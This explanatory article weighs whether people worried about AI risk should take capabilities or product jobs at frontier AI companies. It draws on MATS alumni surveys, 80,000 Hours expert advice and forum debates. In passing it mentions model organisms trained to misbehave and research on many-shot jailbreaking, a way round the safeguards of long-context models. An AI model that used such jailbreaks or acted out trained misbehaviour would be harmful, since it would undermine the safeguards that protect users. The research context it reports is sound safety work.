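# Taking a capabilities or product job at a frontier AI company when no safety role is open

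## What the choice is and who faces it

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable general AI models. Most of their staff improve the models' abilities or turn them into products, and a much smaller group works on keeping them from doing severe harm. People who worry about advanced AI usually want to join the smaller group. Many cannot, and some of them consider taking one of the other jobs instead, for what it might lead to or the good they might do from inside. The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and advisers concerned with severe risks from AI, has debated this choice for years, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours has revised its guidance on it since 2023.

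A fallback job is a capabilities or product role that a person takes after looking for a safety role and not getting one. For example, a 27-year-old software engineer might decide that AI safety matters more than her current job. She wins a place on a research fellowship, writes a workshop paper, and applies to a dozen safety teams over the next year. Two interview her through the final round, but neither makes an offer. Then a frontier company offers her a job on its pretraining team or on the team that builds its coding product. She would earn far more than a research grant pays and learn how people build large models. She would also be making AI more powerful or more marketable, even though its growing power was what worried her in the first place. Her alternatives are a short grant for independent research, an ordinary software job, or another round of applications.

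The engineer is invented, but real people have been in similar situations. MATS, a large fellowship that pairs trainees with established AI safety researchers, surveyed its alumni in 2024. One wrote that they had applied "for years now" to any safety position that fitted their constraints, and that they found short-term grants too stressful. Another listed their current work as "Pretraining team at Anthropic".

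### The jobs

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main purpose is to make AI models more powerful. Pretraining is the clearest example. In this long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. An engineer on a pretraining team might adjust the mix of data or write the code that keeps thousands of chips synchronized.

Product roles cover everyone who builds, sells or supports the company's products, including engineers on a coding assistant, account managers who sign up banks, recruiters and press officers. Most of them never work on training runs, but the revenue they bring in helps pay for future ones.

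People in safety roles work directly on reducing severe risks. One of the MATS alumni was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study how misbehaviour arises. Other safety staff write risk policy or protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

These categories overlap in practice, and the standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, researchers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then they adjust the first model until its answers score well. Its developers meant RLHF as safety work that would make a model do what people want, but it also turned raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, which made them worth paying for. Ryan Kidd, co-executive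 director of MATS, used an aeroplane analogy to describe this in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Capabilities work is supposed to be the engine and safety work the steering, but once passengers saw that the plane would land where they wanted, they got on board and asked for a bigger engine.

Kidd concluded that "all safety work is capabilities work". The only exception he could imagine was a sealed laboratory with fully trusted staff, strict secrecy agreements and enormous resources, which releases nothing until the end. If he is right, the job the engineer wanted and the job she has been offered differ in degree, which makes the offer look a little better. But the two jobs are not the same. Kidd himself still counts safety and capabilities roles separately, and a team that studies deception in models has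 a different purpose from one that tunes training data for higher scores.

People usually sort roles by main purpose, but at least one critic of OpenAI sorts them by effect, counting a role as safety only if any qualified person who filled it would advance safety faster than capabilities. By that test, the critic expects to find almost no safety roles at OpenAI. The test is harder to apply because nobody can measure either speed, but it points to a real weakness in job titles. One MATS alumnus described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which can't be classified by title alone. An applicant would learn more by asking what the team would regard as a good year.

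### The terms of the argument

The main benefit of a fallback job is career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that let a person do more good later. The alumnus bound for Hubinger's team, a safety role, listed savings and engineering experience at a frontier company among the reasons for going. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, extended the idea to people who leave the field for a while. Alumni who go back to industry still count as successes for the programme if they do more alignment-relevant work or pick up skills that later get them hired for it. Someone already inside a company may also hope to transfer from their first team to a safety team. How much employers on safety teams value capabilities experience is disputed.

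Acceleration means bringing forward the arrival of very powerful AI. People who think society needs more time to prepare consider it harmful. One employee's contribution is presumably small, but a small share of a very large harm can still be large, so the dispute is as much about the size of the effect as about whether it is good or bad. Product roles can accelerate AI too, though indirectly, because sales pay for chips and attract investors.

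Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work had the person declined the job. Kidd reasoned this way about RLHF on the podcast. He thought the idea was "in the water" and that others would soon have developed it, though he put himself at 50-50 on whether the technique had pushed capabilities forward needlessly. In the 2023 post he made a different claim about replaceability. He believed that most MATS trainees would have ended up working in AI without the programme, because most were already graduate students in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. That claim is about the person's career and leaves open whether the company would have found an equally good engineer for the job. The engineer weighing her offer mainly needs to know the latter, but arguments about fallback jobs often confuse the two.

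Co-option is a change of views or conduct in the employer's favour that comes from pay, status or colleagues rather than good arguments. A new employee who comes to think her company's models are less dangerous may have learned something, since insiders see evidence that outsiders lack, but her colleagues and her shares may also have influenced her. The two can feel the same to her, so her confidence that she has resisted co-option is weak evidence that she has.

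### Why safety openings run short

MATS is a training programme, a step short of a job. It had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every eighteen applicants. Kidd had put the acceptance rate at about 15% some time before the 2024 survey came out.

Yet safety organisations say they are short of people, and Kidd gave an explanation on the podcast that fits both complaints. The teams have money and are growing fast (he estimated that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year), but they have few managers. He believed that one person on that team had eighteen direct reports. Such a team considers whether each candidate is good enough to justify the extra supervision and could soon supervise others. People who have done "some moderate re-skilling", in his phrase, don't meet that standard, so hiring managers leave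 the post open.

Kidd runs MATS, a programme that promises to help people clear the hiring bar, so he has some interest in this diagnosis. Its results support the part about applicants, at least. MATS followed up the trainees who stayed on for an extension after its spring 2024 cohort. Within five months 61% worked full-time on AI safety, but by December 2024 17% had found no employment. Most had aimed for a frontier company, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. A further 6% were building skills in industry outside safety, which is the closest thing to a fallback in the MATS figures. The percentages fit a group of about eighteen, so 6% would be one person.

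### How many people take this route

No one knows precisely how many people face this choice. The most quoted figures come from the 2024 MATS alumni survey, which 72 people answered, 46% of those who had been through the first four MATS programmes. Of the respondents, 49% worked on AI alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on AI capabilities.

The 1.4% is one person out of 72, and an erratum to the survey makes the count even less certain. MATS first listed five alumni in capabilities work, then removed two because they had not finished the programme within the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three replied late, in September 2024, so they were left out of the percentages. Including them would give three out of 74, or about 4%. Two of the three described the jobs at Anthropic already quoted, and the third was working with "AI safety-boosting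 startups" at a business incubator. So not everyone who ticked the capabilities box meant a job at a frontier company, and one of them might well have ticked a safety box instead.

The larger problem is response bias. Alumni who left safety research for a pretraining team were probably less likely to reply, since they had less reason to fill in a form from a safety fellowship and were perhaps embarrassed to do so. The response rate was 46%, so about 85 alumni did not reply. If one in ten of them had gone into capabilities work, the share across all alumni would be about 6%, more than four times the published figure. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the survey results don't rule it out.

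A later figure from MATS suggests that the gap is real. It appeared in the comments under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds MATS. One reader worried that training programmes feed people into capabilities work and so shorten the time before powerful AI arrives. Another used the 2024 survey to estimate that about three alumni work in capabilities for every hundred in safety. Kidd reported a much higher share in capabilities, writing that the programme's long-run career data "indicates our alumni are employed in safety to capabilities roles 8:1".

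At 8 to 1, one in nine alumni in safety or capabilities roles works on capabilities, compared with about one in thirty-six in the survey. Kidd's ratio deserves more weight because he had good reason to prefer the survey's number and had records that follow people over time. But he gave no counts and did not define a capabilities role, so it is unclear how he classified an engineer on a product team. He does not think the leakage is a reason to stop. In the same comment, he guessed that a programme would break even with about one new safety researcher for every hundred new capabilities researchers. In 2023 he had valued one safety trainee at five to ten capabilities researchers. Both figures are value judgements, and a reader could reject them while accepting the 8 to 1 ratio.

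A wider count from outside MATS covered the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including several in AI governance. Of these people, 218 had been at MATS. In reply to a comment, the compiler estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked for frontier companies, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. The compiler had worked quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who was in AI safety, and advised readers to treat the results as directional.

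The estimate measures something different from Kidd's. It includes policy, communications and product staff as well as people who train models, which raises it. The word "explicitly" also raises it, because companies use vague titles. The alumnus who was joining Hubinger's safety team was doing so as a "Member of Technical Staff", and someone whose profile listed only that title could be counted among the 30. But the denominator includes many people with no technical training, whom no pretraining team would hire, and this lowers the estimate. A figure of 4.5% across all nine fellowships could therefore be consistent with a higher one for MATS alone.

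The newest survey, by MATS, does not separate safety work at frontier labs from capabilities work. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS collected 123 replies and analysed 106 of them by cohort. In the resulting table, the share of respondents counted under work at a frontier lab ranges from 50% to 100% across cohorts and averages about 81% when weighted by cohort size. The share counted under AI safety organisations averages about 95% by the same method, so most respondents must appear in both columns. That would make sense if a researcher on a safety team at Anthropic counted in each. MATS's written summary puts work at safety organisations at 50–80% or more, which does not match the table well. MATS warns that the respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its own impact.

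In a recent call for applications, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. If that figure and the 8 to 1 ratio come from the same records, about a tenth of alumni are in capabilities roles and another tenth are doing something else. This is probably the best available guess for MATS.

None of these numbers is a count of fallback jobs. To identify a fallback job, a researcher would have to know what the person wanted at the time, which safety roles they applied for and who turned them down. The published results don't pair that history with the job the person took. The alumnus on Anthropic's pretraining team may have tried for a safety role for a year without success, may have preferred pretraining, or may have believed that Anthropic's success is itself good for safety. Some alumni now in safety roles may have held a fallback job before that,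 which a survey of current employment would miss.

The counts also leave out the people most likely to face the choice, because they cover only people who won a fellowship place, and most applicants do not. Kidd noted that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in safety research, who cannot find better options. A frontier company might want to hire a number of them. At the summer 2026 rate, MATS rejects about 2,000 applicants per cohort, several times the number of people in any of the surveys, and no one has published a count of where they go.

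## The case for taking the job

People who defend taking the job usually argue that frontier AI companies already attract so much money that one more engineer hardly changes when powerful AI arrives. They also argue that the job teaches skills that safety work needs, and that an engineer inside the company can try to move to a safety team, influence how colleagues think about risk, and warn the public if the company does something reckless. Finally, they argue that if everyone who worries about AI stayed away, the companies would press on with people who don't worry about it.

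The case for taking the job doesn't require all of these arguments. An engineer who plans to leave for a nonprofit after two years doesn't need to transfer to a safety role, and one who wants to change a company's culture may not care where else her skills would be useful. But nearly everyone who makes the case relies on the claim that one hire adds little, because otherwise the harm could outweigh the benefits.

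### What 11 experts advised

The fullest set of expert answers is 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. The charity asked whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take "roles that advance AI capabilities". It approached the 22 people it thought best informed, knowing their views varied, and published the 11 replies in full. They probably date from around 2023, since one warns against reproducing GPT-4.

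By a rough sorting, five of the eleven experts (1, 4, 8, 10 and 11) would permit such roles, mostly with conditions. Four (3, 5, 7 and 9) advise against them by default, and two (2 and 6) judge by the type of work. 80,000 Hours thought the replies probably covered the range of views in the larger group. But the five-to-four split doesn't show which view is more common, because the charity picked people for their variety and half of them didn't answer.

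The question was also broader than the one facing someone who has failed to get a safety role. Expert 2 wrote only about safety research that is closely tied to capabilities. Expert 6's advice is much closer to the engineer's problem, and following it would mean turning down one of her two possible offers. Expert 6 advised against working on the bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), even to help a career, unless the work clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards. The main example was making large-model training more efficient, which is what many pretraining engineers do. The coding product might be acceptable, since Expert 6 thought that some work makes models more useful without making them more dangerous, though its success could also draw more investment into AI.

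The five experts in favour attached conditions that take some discipline to meet. Expert 4 favoured taking a capabilities role to learn skills if the person kept friends who worry about AI risk and kept reading about it, but opposed it otherwise. Expert 10 wanted employees to question what the company does and to avoid any financial or psychological position that would make it hard to leave.

### Good in itself, or worth the cost

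Some defenders believe that capabilities work at the right company makes the world safer. Others accept that it does some harm and expect later safety work to make up for it. In a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nick Joseph, who led the pretraining team at Anthropic, defended taking a capabilities job for its direct effects but was "pretty sceptical" about taking one to build career capital.

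Joseph argued that safety research often depends on advances in capabilities. His example was a paper on many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting round the safeguards of models that accept very long inputs. Anthropic's safety researchers could study it only because such models existed. He also hoped that a company with leading models could show its competitors how to deploy them responsibly. A crisis before the launch of Claude 3 Opus reassured him. His team had no capacity for a critical research project, so Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, and most of his own team worked on it for two weeks. Joseph concluded that the safety staff also wanted Anthropic to stay at the frontier. They probably did, but they had chosen to work at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

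Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now advises Anthropic on preparing for advanced AI, made a similar case in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He thinks a company can reduce some risks only if it is competitive. A competitive company can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, put pressure on rivals by attracting recruits with its responsible conduct, and publish evidence about how powerful models behave. If he is right, the people who keep the models competitive contribute to all of this, even if they never work on safety.

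Expert 10 in the 80,000 Hours survey argued that speeding up capabilities is bad, other things being equal, but that one engineer or researcher usually adds little and the benefits can easily outweigh the harm. Expert 10 counted career capital and help to the organisation among the benefits.

An engineer will find it hard to rely fully on both defences. If she does little harm because she adds little to the models, she can't claim much credit for keeping her company competitive. Joseph answered by looking at the company as a whole and asking whether the world would be on a better path if Anthropic had better models. Someone who joins for his reason should want her work to matter, and she has to be right about the company. If she joins because she thinks the job's harm is tolerable, she should hope her capabilities work matters very little, and she has to be right about what she will do afterwards.

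### How little one hire adds

Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey gave the fullest version of the argument from commercial incentives. Expert 8 argued that companies already stood to gain billions of dollars by improving their models, so a few more people motivated by safety would add little to the effort, about one part in 6,000 each by the expert's estimate. The expert didn't extend this argument to large companies or funders, whose decisions have much more effect than one person's work.

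In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky considered what would happen if everyone in the world who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected only "a slight slowing down", because others who want to win would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but he thought this outcome would be bad on net. He also rejected the idea that worried people should abstain to set an example, as people do when they refuse to litter. That reasoning works when others are making the same choice for the same reasons, and he believes most of the people racing to build AI don't want to slow down.

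Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, noted that the marriage gives Karnofsky a large financial stake in the company's success. Karnofsky told listeners to judge his arguments without trusting him.

The claim supports the engineer's case only if she is easy to replace or a small part of a very large effort, which is more plausible for some jobs than others. Expert 1 applied it to junior technical staff, but not to raising funds for a company or publicising its capabilities results. That work is usually senior, can do far more to speed up AI progress, and teaches little that safety projects need. Expert 1 thought such jobs were bad choices unless the person really backed the company. A product job is therefore not necessarily less harmful than a capabilities job.

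The argument is also weaker for an unusually good employee. Expert 11 considered someone whose insight could bring AGI six months closer, and replied that she could decide whether to tell her employer. That assumes she would recognise the idea's importance and withhold it from an employer who pays her for ideas.

Because she is only one person, both the harm and the good she does may be small, and the harm could still be larger. Defenders therefore need a reason to think she would matter more as a safety-minded colleague than as an engineer. The best reason is that safety-minded colleagues are scarcer. A company with thousands of engineers and few people who worry about catastrophe would gain little from one more engineer and perhaps a good deal from one more person who does.

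A few experts also doubted that acceleration is wholly bad. Expert 4 suggested that if AGI arrives sooner, fewer companies will be building it at the critical time. Expert 6 thought that spending more on large models now could leave less room for a sudden jump in spending later, giving society longer to adapt to systems just short of AGI. Neither was confident, and Expert 4 listed downsides about as large as the benefit, including less time for alignment research and less time for worried people to reach senior positions.

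### What the job teaches

Expert 1 was the most encouraging of the 80,000 Hours respondents about the skills such a job builds. Expert 1 thought that if an engineer or researcher early in her career would find the work more interesting and a better fit than her other options, the good from developing her abilities would probably outweigh the harm from her junior contribution. This held even for people who consider capabilities work quite harmful, in Expert 1's view, but not for those highly confident that it is extremely harmful.

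Expert 8 valued the training for a different reason. The field of AI safety keeps widening, and approaches that once looked peripheral, such as mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), are now considered worth pursuing. Expert 8 expected the same to happen to areas that look like capabilities work now, including robustness and continuous learning. On this view, nobody knows exactly which skills safety will need, so people worried about AI should spread out and learn many.

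The engineer would still have to learn something at the company that she couldn't learn elsewhere. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Joseph said he was most excited to hire strong engineers. He thought they could build their skills in almost any software job, or by contributing to open-source projects, and then learn the necessary machine learning very quickly. If so, the ordinary software job she is comparing with the offer might teach much of what she needs. The frontier company would still give her practice at training very large models, which few other employers can offer.

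She also needs enough time to use what she learns. Joseph recalled that perhaps tens of people worked on large language models in 2021, and thousands by 2024. He thought people do the most good early in a field growing that fast, and that someone who expects powerful AI in five years gives up a large part of that time by spending two years on training.

Forecasts have since made this more pressing. In a podcast interview (Qureshi, 2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. An engineer who joined in late 2026 and stayed for two years would finish just before that date. Todd didn't want everyone to plan for the shortest timeline, and in one of his scenarios AI progress levels off for decades. He also thought a fresh graduate and a senior government official should time their efforts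 differently because they have such different influence today. A junior engineer has less to lose by waiting than an experienced researcher, but she still has to leave before the opportunity passes. Expert 1 warned of people who keep getting promoted in a comfortable capabilities job and never get around to core safety work.

### What an insider can do

Expert 1 advised readers to ask directly about safety teams rather than assume that a pure capabilities role was the only one on offer. People who joined other teams, the expert added, could often shift their work towards safety projects. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that when safety staff leave, companies tend to move capabilities staff into their places. He raised this as a caution for anyone taking a safety job at a company they distrust, since the company might have filled the post internally anyway. But it could also give someone on a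 capabilities team a way into safety work. The safety team would need a vacancy and someone to manage the new member, and the shortage of managers that Kidd described would affect internal candidates too.

The permissive experts disagreed about how much influence an ordinary employee has. Expert 8 thought that much of safety researchers' value came from influencing the norms of their companies and of machine learning as a whole, so safety-minded people should work outside safety teams as well. Expert 10 wanted employees to spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well and the rest asking about the company's decisions and objecting when necessary. Criticism carries more weight from a high performer, and Expert 10 saw employees as part of an organisation's "conscience". But Expert 4 would take a job to lobby from inside only if the position was very senior.

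Few fallback jobs would meet Expert 11's standard for capabilities work. Expert 11 believed that the outcome of transformative AI depends mainly on whether the first few companies to build it can deal with one another and the public in good faith. On this view, a capabilities job is worth taking if the employee can honestly lower, by about 1%, one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it after building transformative AI first. A tenth of that might be too little. Nobody can measure such a change, and a new engineer on a coding product would rarely deal with rival companies. Expert 11 advised people who can't tell whether they are having this effect to avoid capabilities research entirely.

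Someone in a capabilities job might be able to warn the public of a danger. Defenders of taking such jobs argue in forum debates that capabilities staff may see developments that the company doesn't show its safety team, and that people find it harder to dismiss a frightened engineer than a safety researcher. The employee would have to recognise the danger in time and be willing to risk their career by speaking out.

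### Who stays if the worried leave

One forum commenter compared the departure of worried staff to evaporative cooling, in which the fastest molecules escape first and leave the remaining liquid colder. The people most worried about AI feel the most pressure to quit a capabilities team, and when they go, the average level of concern falls. The next most worried then have fewer allies, and some of them leave too. The company ends up with much the same technical ability but fewer people likely to object.

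This gives replaceability a second role in the argument. If another engineer would do the same work just as well but without her fears, her refusal doesn't change the models and leaves the team with one fewer worried person. That is a reason to take the job only if her place would really go to someone less worried, her presence would change what the team does, and she would stay worried herself. The commenter who made the comparison wouldn't advise most safety-minded people to take capabilities work, and expected only some of them to do any good there. Someone can also want worried staff to stay without wanting more to join, because long-serving staff already have the standing that a newcomer would have to build.

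Some of the pressure not to take these jobs comes from friends. Eevee (2023) wrote *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* after overhearing a joke at a party about somebody's employer. EAs are members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on AI safety. Eevee accepted criticism of organisations but asked EAs not to criticise a person's career choices unless that person wanted feedback. Outsiders rarely know why someone took a job. The person may have a considered plan to reduce risk, or the job may simply pay better than those at other safety organisations.

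The plea covers fewer people than its title suggests. Many readers took it as a defence of capabilities staff, and Eevee edited the post to say that it concerned people who do safety work at large AI companies. In the comments, Eevee wrote that choosing capabilities research "seems morally wrong" for engineers with plenty of alternatives, but that since capabilities teams exist, it was better to have worried engineers on them.

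Readers mostly disliked the post. The highest-scoring reply, from a commenter named Habryka, argued that career choices should affect a person's standing in the community because people affect the world mostly through their work. Another commenter, Larks, thought that effective altruists at these companies were often doing good, since developing AI safely depends on persuading the people who build it to worry. But Larks wouldn't accept pay as an excuse for serious harm. A good salary is an ordinary reason to take a job, and it can be reason enough for someone who has already concluded that the harm is small, but it isn't evidence that the harm is small.

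## The case against taking the job

Critics of taking the job make three claims, and many make all three. The first is that bringing advanced AI closer leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. The second is that a person shouldn't help build something she believes may kill everyone, even if somebody else would build it in her place. The third is that worried staff make a company look more careful than it is, which helps it hire, sell and avoid regulation. A reply to one claim often doesn't answer the others. An engineer who could show that her work would bring advanced AI only a few minutes closer would have a good answer to the first claim but none to the second.

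The critics also disagree about which jobs to refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made one of the bluntest objections in early 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He called the charity's guidelines "very wrong", but he accepted safety roles if the applicant had checked that the team did real safety work that wouldn't improve capabilities. He also thought a position at Anthropic was worth considering for someone who had investigated the company and would quit if asked to do something harmful. He rejected building frontier models at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or influence. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours survey distinguished between teams, saying that some companies the AI safety community criticises have teams that care about alignment, while some that talk a great deal about safety have large teams speeding up capabilities.

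Others reject safety jobs at these companies as well as capabilities and product jobs. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that even safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic can expect to do more harm than good. Joe Rogero (2025), in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, wrote that several promising software engineers had asked him whether to take such a job and that he always says no. He advises against joining any organisation explicitly trying to build AGI. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum writer called on current lab employees to quit.

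### Less time to solve the problem

Rogero thinks no company has a workable method for making AI systems safe once they are smarter than people, or is likely to find one before it builds such a system. If he is right, research that brings those systems closer leaves less time to find a method.

Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey partly agreed with the usual reply that safety researchers learn more from more capable models, but gave an example in which speeding up AI still leaves less of a safety problem solved. Suppose humanity could last five years after inventing AGI before someone destroyed the world with it, and a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but 10 years with one. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years. They would have to solve the other half before AGI arrived, which would take ten years at a steady pace. If AGI came in eight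 years, a tenth of the problem would remain unsolved. Each year of acceleration removes a year of research before AGI, and with it a twentieth of the solution, even though having an AGI doubles the pace of research.

The example depends on how much AGI speeds up the research. If the same problem took two years with an AGI to study, five years would be plenty and an earlier arrival would do no harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt hoped for something like this in his reply to Remmelt. He thought rough alignment techniques might work long enough for AI systems to do the crucial safety research themselves. Remmelt answered that people who hope for this haven't investigated the basic limits on controlling any such system.

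Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mowshowitz for 80,000 Hours, suggested that an extra person adds proportionally less to capabilities work than to safety work, because capabilities work is so much larger. He suspected it would be a good trade if OpenAI's GPT-5 team and its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, each gained one equally able person. Mowshowitz guessed that it would be a bad trade, because alignment researchers cooperate across organisations while OpenAI's capabilities team was out in front by itself, but he added that he hadn't thought about it much. His guess also relied on frontier teams being small, since each person's share shrinks as teams grow. By his count, OpenAI then had fewer than 1,000 employees in all departments.

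The engineer's plan is worse than Wiblin's trade because she would do the capabilities work now and the safety work later, if at all. Mowshowitz warned that she might absorb the company's culture, that she might never get to enlarge the safety team, and that one more safety researcher will be worth less once the field has grown.

Mowshowitz gave some weight to the worry that a slowdown now would only lead to a sudden jump later, as unused chips pile up. But he replied that better models also lead people to invest in more chips, and that anyone who thinks hardware alone determines the pace of AI progress should be trying to slow hardware and has no reason to work at OpenAI.

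A commenter under Rogero's post attacked a different premise, that the companies are bound to fail. The commenter argued that if they have even a 20% chance of building a safely aligned superintelligence, someone who raised that to 20.01% would have achieved something enormous. Another commenter supposed that nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of success given enough time, and asked how much the companies' gain of 0.01 percentage points might reduce it. That reply put the break-even reduction at 0.0025 points, which makes sense if either success would be enough and the two are independent. The companies' gain helps only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it raises the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. A loss to the nonprofits matters in the 80% of cases where the companies fail, so a loss of 0.0025 points cancels the gain.

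The first commenter thought such numbers were unrealistic, and nobody has evidence for the 80%. But that commenter was defending alignment work inside the companies. An engineer on a pretraining team would add to the loss and would do little for the gain until she moved to a safety team.

Rogero also disputes the benefits that defenders weigh against the lost time. He considers the companies poor places to learn, with chaotic teams, high turnover and little mentoring, and he thinks that anyone they hire for machine learning research can probably do good research elsewhere already. The engineer may have the ability, but she still needs someone to pay for the research, and safety teams have rejected her a dozen times. His doubts about whistleblowing are more persuasive. He expects companies to keep the most important information for senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, so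 she is tempted to wait, and there may never be a single event that outsiders recognise as proof of danger.

### Helping to build it

Mowshowitz also had an objection that doesn't depend on how much the engineer speeds anything up. He told 80,000 Hours that doing active harm now in the hope of helping later is "just not how morality works", and compared it to joining the tobacco company Philip Morris to do good afterwards. He didn't rule out every job that does some harm. But he supposed that about 2,000 people were, in effect, working mainly towards the world's destruction, and he asked her to get her career capital without becoming one of them. He thought almost any other company that builds things with AI would teach her a lot while adding far less to the danger.

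This objection concerns the work itself, so it holds even if her effect is tiny. If the company would otherwise hire someone equally good, accepting the offer doesn't bring powerful AI any sooner, and the argument about time gives her no reason to refuse. But she would still spend her working days doing her best to strengthen a system that she believes may kill everyone. Mowshowitz said he wouldn't work for torturers in order to understand them and later oppose them. Few people would change their minds about that job on learning that someone else would take it.

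Planning to do safety work later doesn't answer the objection either. Mowshowitz could accept someone who flies by private jet and buys carbon offsets for the flights, but not someone who flies by private jet to succeed in business and plans to work for the climate after making a fortune. Taking a fallback job in the hope of moving to a safety role looks much more like the second person's plan.

Wiblin challenged the premise that later good can't justify taking part. He had heard of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in factory farming, learned how the industry works, and then used the knowledge at an advocacy organisation. He couldn't dismiss the plan out of hand, though he could never do it himself. Mowshowitz conceded that it "might even be the play" for someone sure of sticking to the plan, but the thought made him feel sick. His concession suggests that he is defending a very strong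 presumption against taking part, not an absolute ban.

A deontological constraint is a rule that holds even when breaking it would bring better results. In *What Deontological Bars?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that someone who cares about results might still keep such a rule, because far more people believe they can foresee the good results of breaking it than actually can. It is therefore safer if everybody keeps the rule, including the few who are right. The engineer has a particular reason to distrust her forecast because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the job that is supposed to help the world is also the most lucrative and exciting one on offer.

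Alexander also asked whether any such rule forbids supporting an AI company. He settled on a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, except where others already break the norm and keeping it would mean losing to them. The exception lets a threatened country keep its army. He concluded that it also permits supporting the least irresponsible AI company, since AI companies already had tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. But he noticed that the same rule would permit someone to become a concentration camp guard because he expected to be 90% as brutal as his colleagues.

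That is a serious problem for the rule, because a reader who is sure that the guard should refuse has good reason to doubt Alexander's verdict on AI companies too. The guard's case also strengthens the point about small effects, since the prisoners would be slightly better off if he took the job. And Alexander was defending people who want a more careful company to win, so his defence doesn't cover an engineer who would accept an offer from any AI company.

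TFD, a forum writer, replied to him in *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, arguing that the rule binds an employee who believes her company is likely to cause great harm, but not one who believes otherwise, even if she is wrong. Mowshowitz had made the same allowance. It would clear Nick Joseph, who thinks his pretraining work at Anthropic makes the world safer. It offers little defense to someone who took such a job as a fallback after seeking a safety role because she thought the models were dangerous. Some people fall in between. One person who works on capabilities at Anthropic wrote in a forum debate that the work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but gave around a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. TFD gave no threshold that would settle such a case.

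### Lending the company a good name

Some critics reject safety roles as well, mainly because of the argument about endorsement. Remmelt gives four reasons against them. Safety researchers can't keep up as other engineers make the models more complex. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help turn them into products. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. And looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers, which Remmelt calls safety-washing.

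Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the comments that being outpaced or reassigned would make safety jobs less useful but not harmful. He thought safety-washing could in principle make them harmful, and Remmelt explained how. Outsiders restrict a company only if they think its systems are dangerous. If the safety team's work improves the systems' apparent safety much more than their actual safety, the company avoids restrictions that would have done more good than the team.

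Cotton-Barratt accepted the logic of this argument but doubted its premise. He argued that investors and regulators probably can't tell a strong safety team from a weak one, so a weaker team would reassure them almost as well. If so, a good researcher who stays away makes the company less safe but barely affects its reputation. Remmelt called this a fair argument and said he would think about it. It is the strongest reply in the thread because, if it is right, safety-washing can happen and still give an individual no reason to refuse the job.

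Derek Shiller asked whether Remmelt would prefer these companies to have no safety staff at all. Remmelt answered that where the roles are close to ceremonial, he would rather the companies left them empty and admitted that they were scaling recklessly. Shiller doubted that the roles were ceremonial. He thought even a powerless safety researcher could keep track of what the company was doing, eat lunch with capabilities staff and leave a record of internal warnings. Rogero faced a similar question about who would align the systems if the leading companies had no alignment researchers. He replied that capabilities staff could probably apply a good method published by outsiders, but that no such method exists.

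In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as one of OpenAI's lead safety researchers, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic in an almost identical role. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took the move as a sign that a commitment to safety may increasingly help companies recruit, and named Anthropic as the main beneficiary so far. But Lazzaro gave no hiring figures. Remmelt's argument also requires that safety teams attract people to capabilities work, and Leike's move doesn't show this because he was a safety researcher. Karnofsky counts the same recruiting advantage as a benefit. The two sides disagree mostly about whether companies deserve their reputation for safety.

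A person in a capabilities or product job lends the company less public credibility than a safety researcher does, but if she sells or promotes its products, her work may itself affect the company's image. Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours survey objected to anything that makes AI companies look very profitable and draws more companies into the field. By that standard, a successful coding product could do as much damage as a published research advance. The expert thought this conduct unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being", and recommended AI jobs at companies that don't advance the frontier of capabilities.

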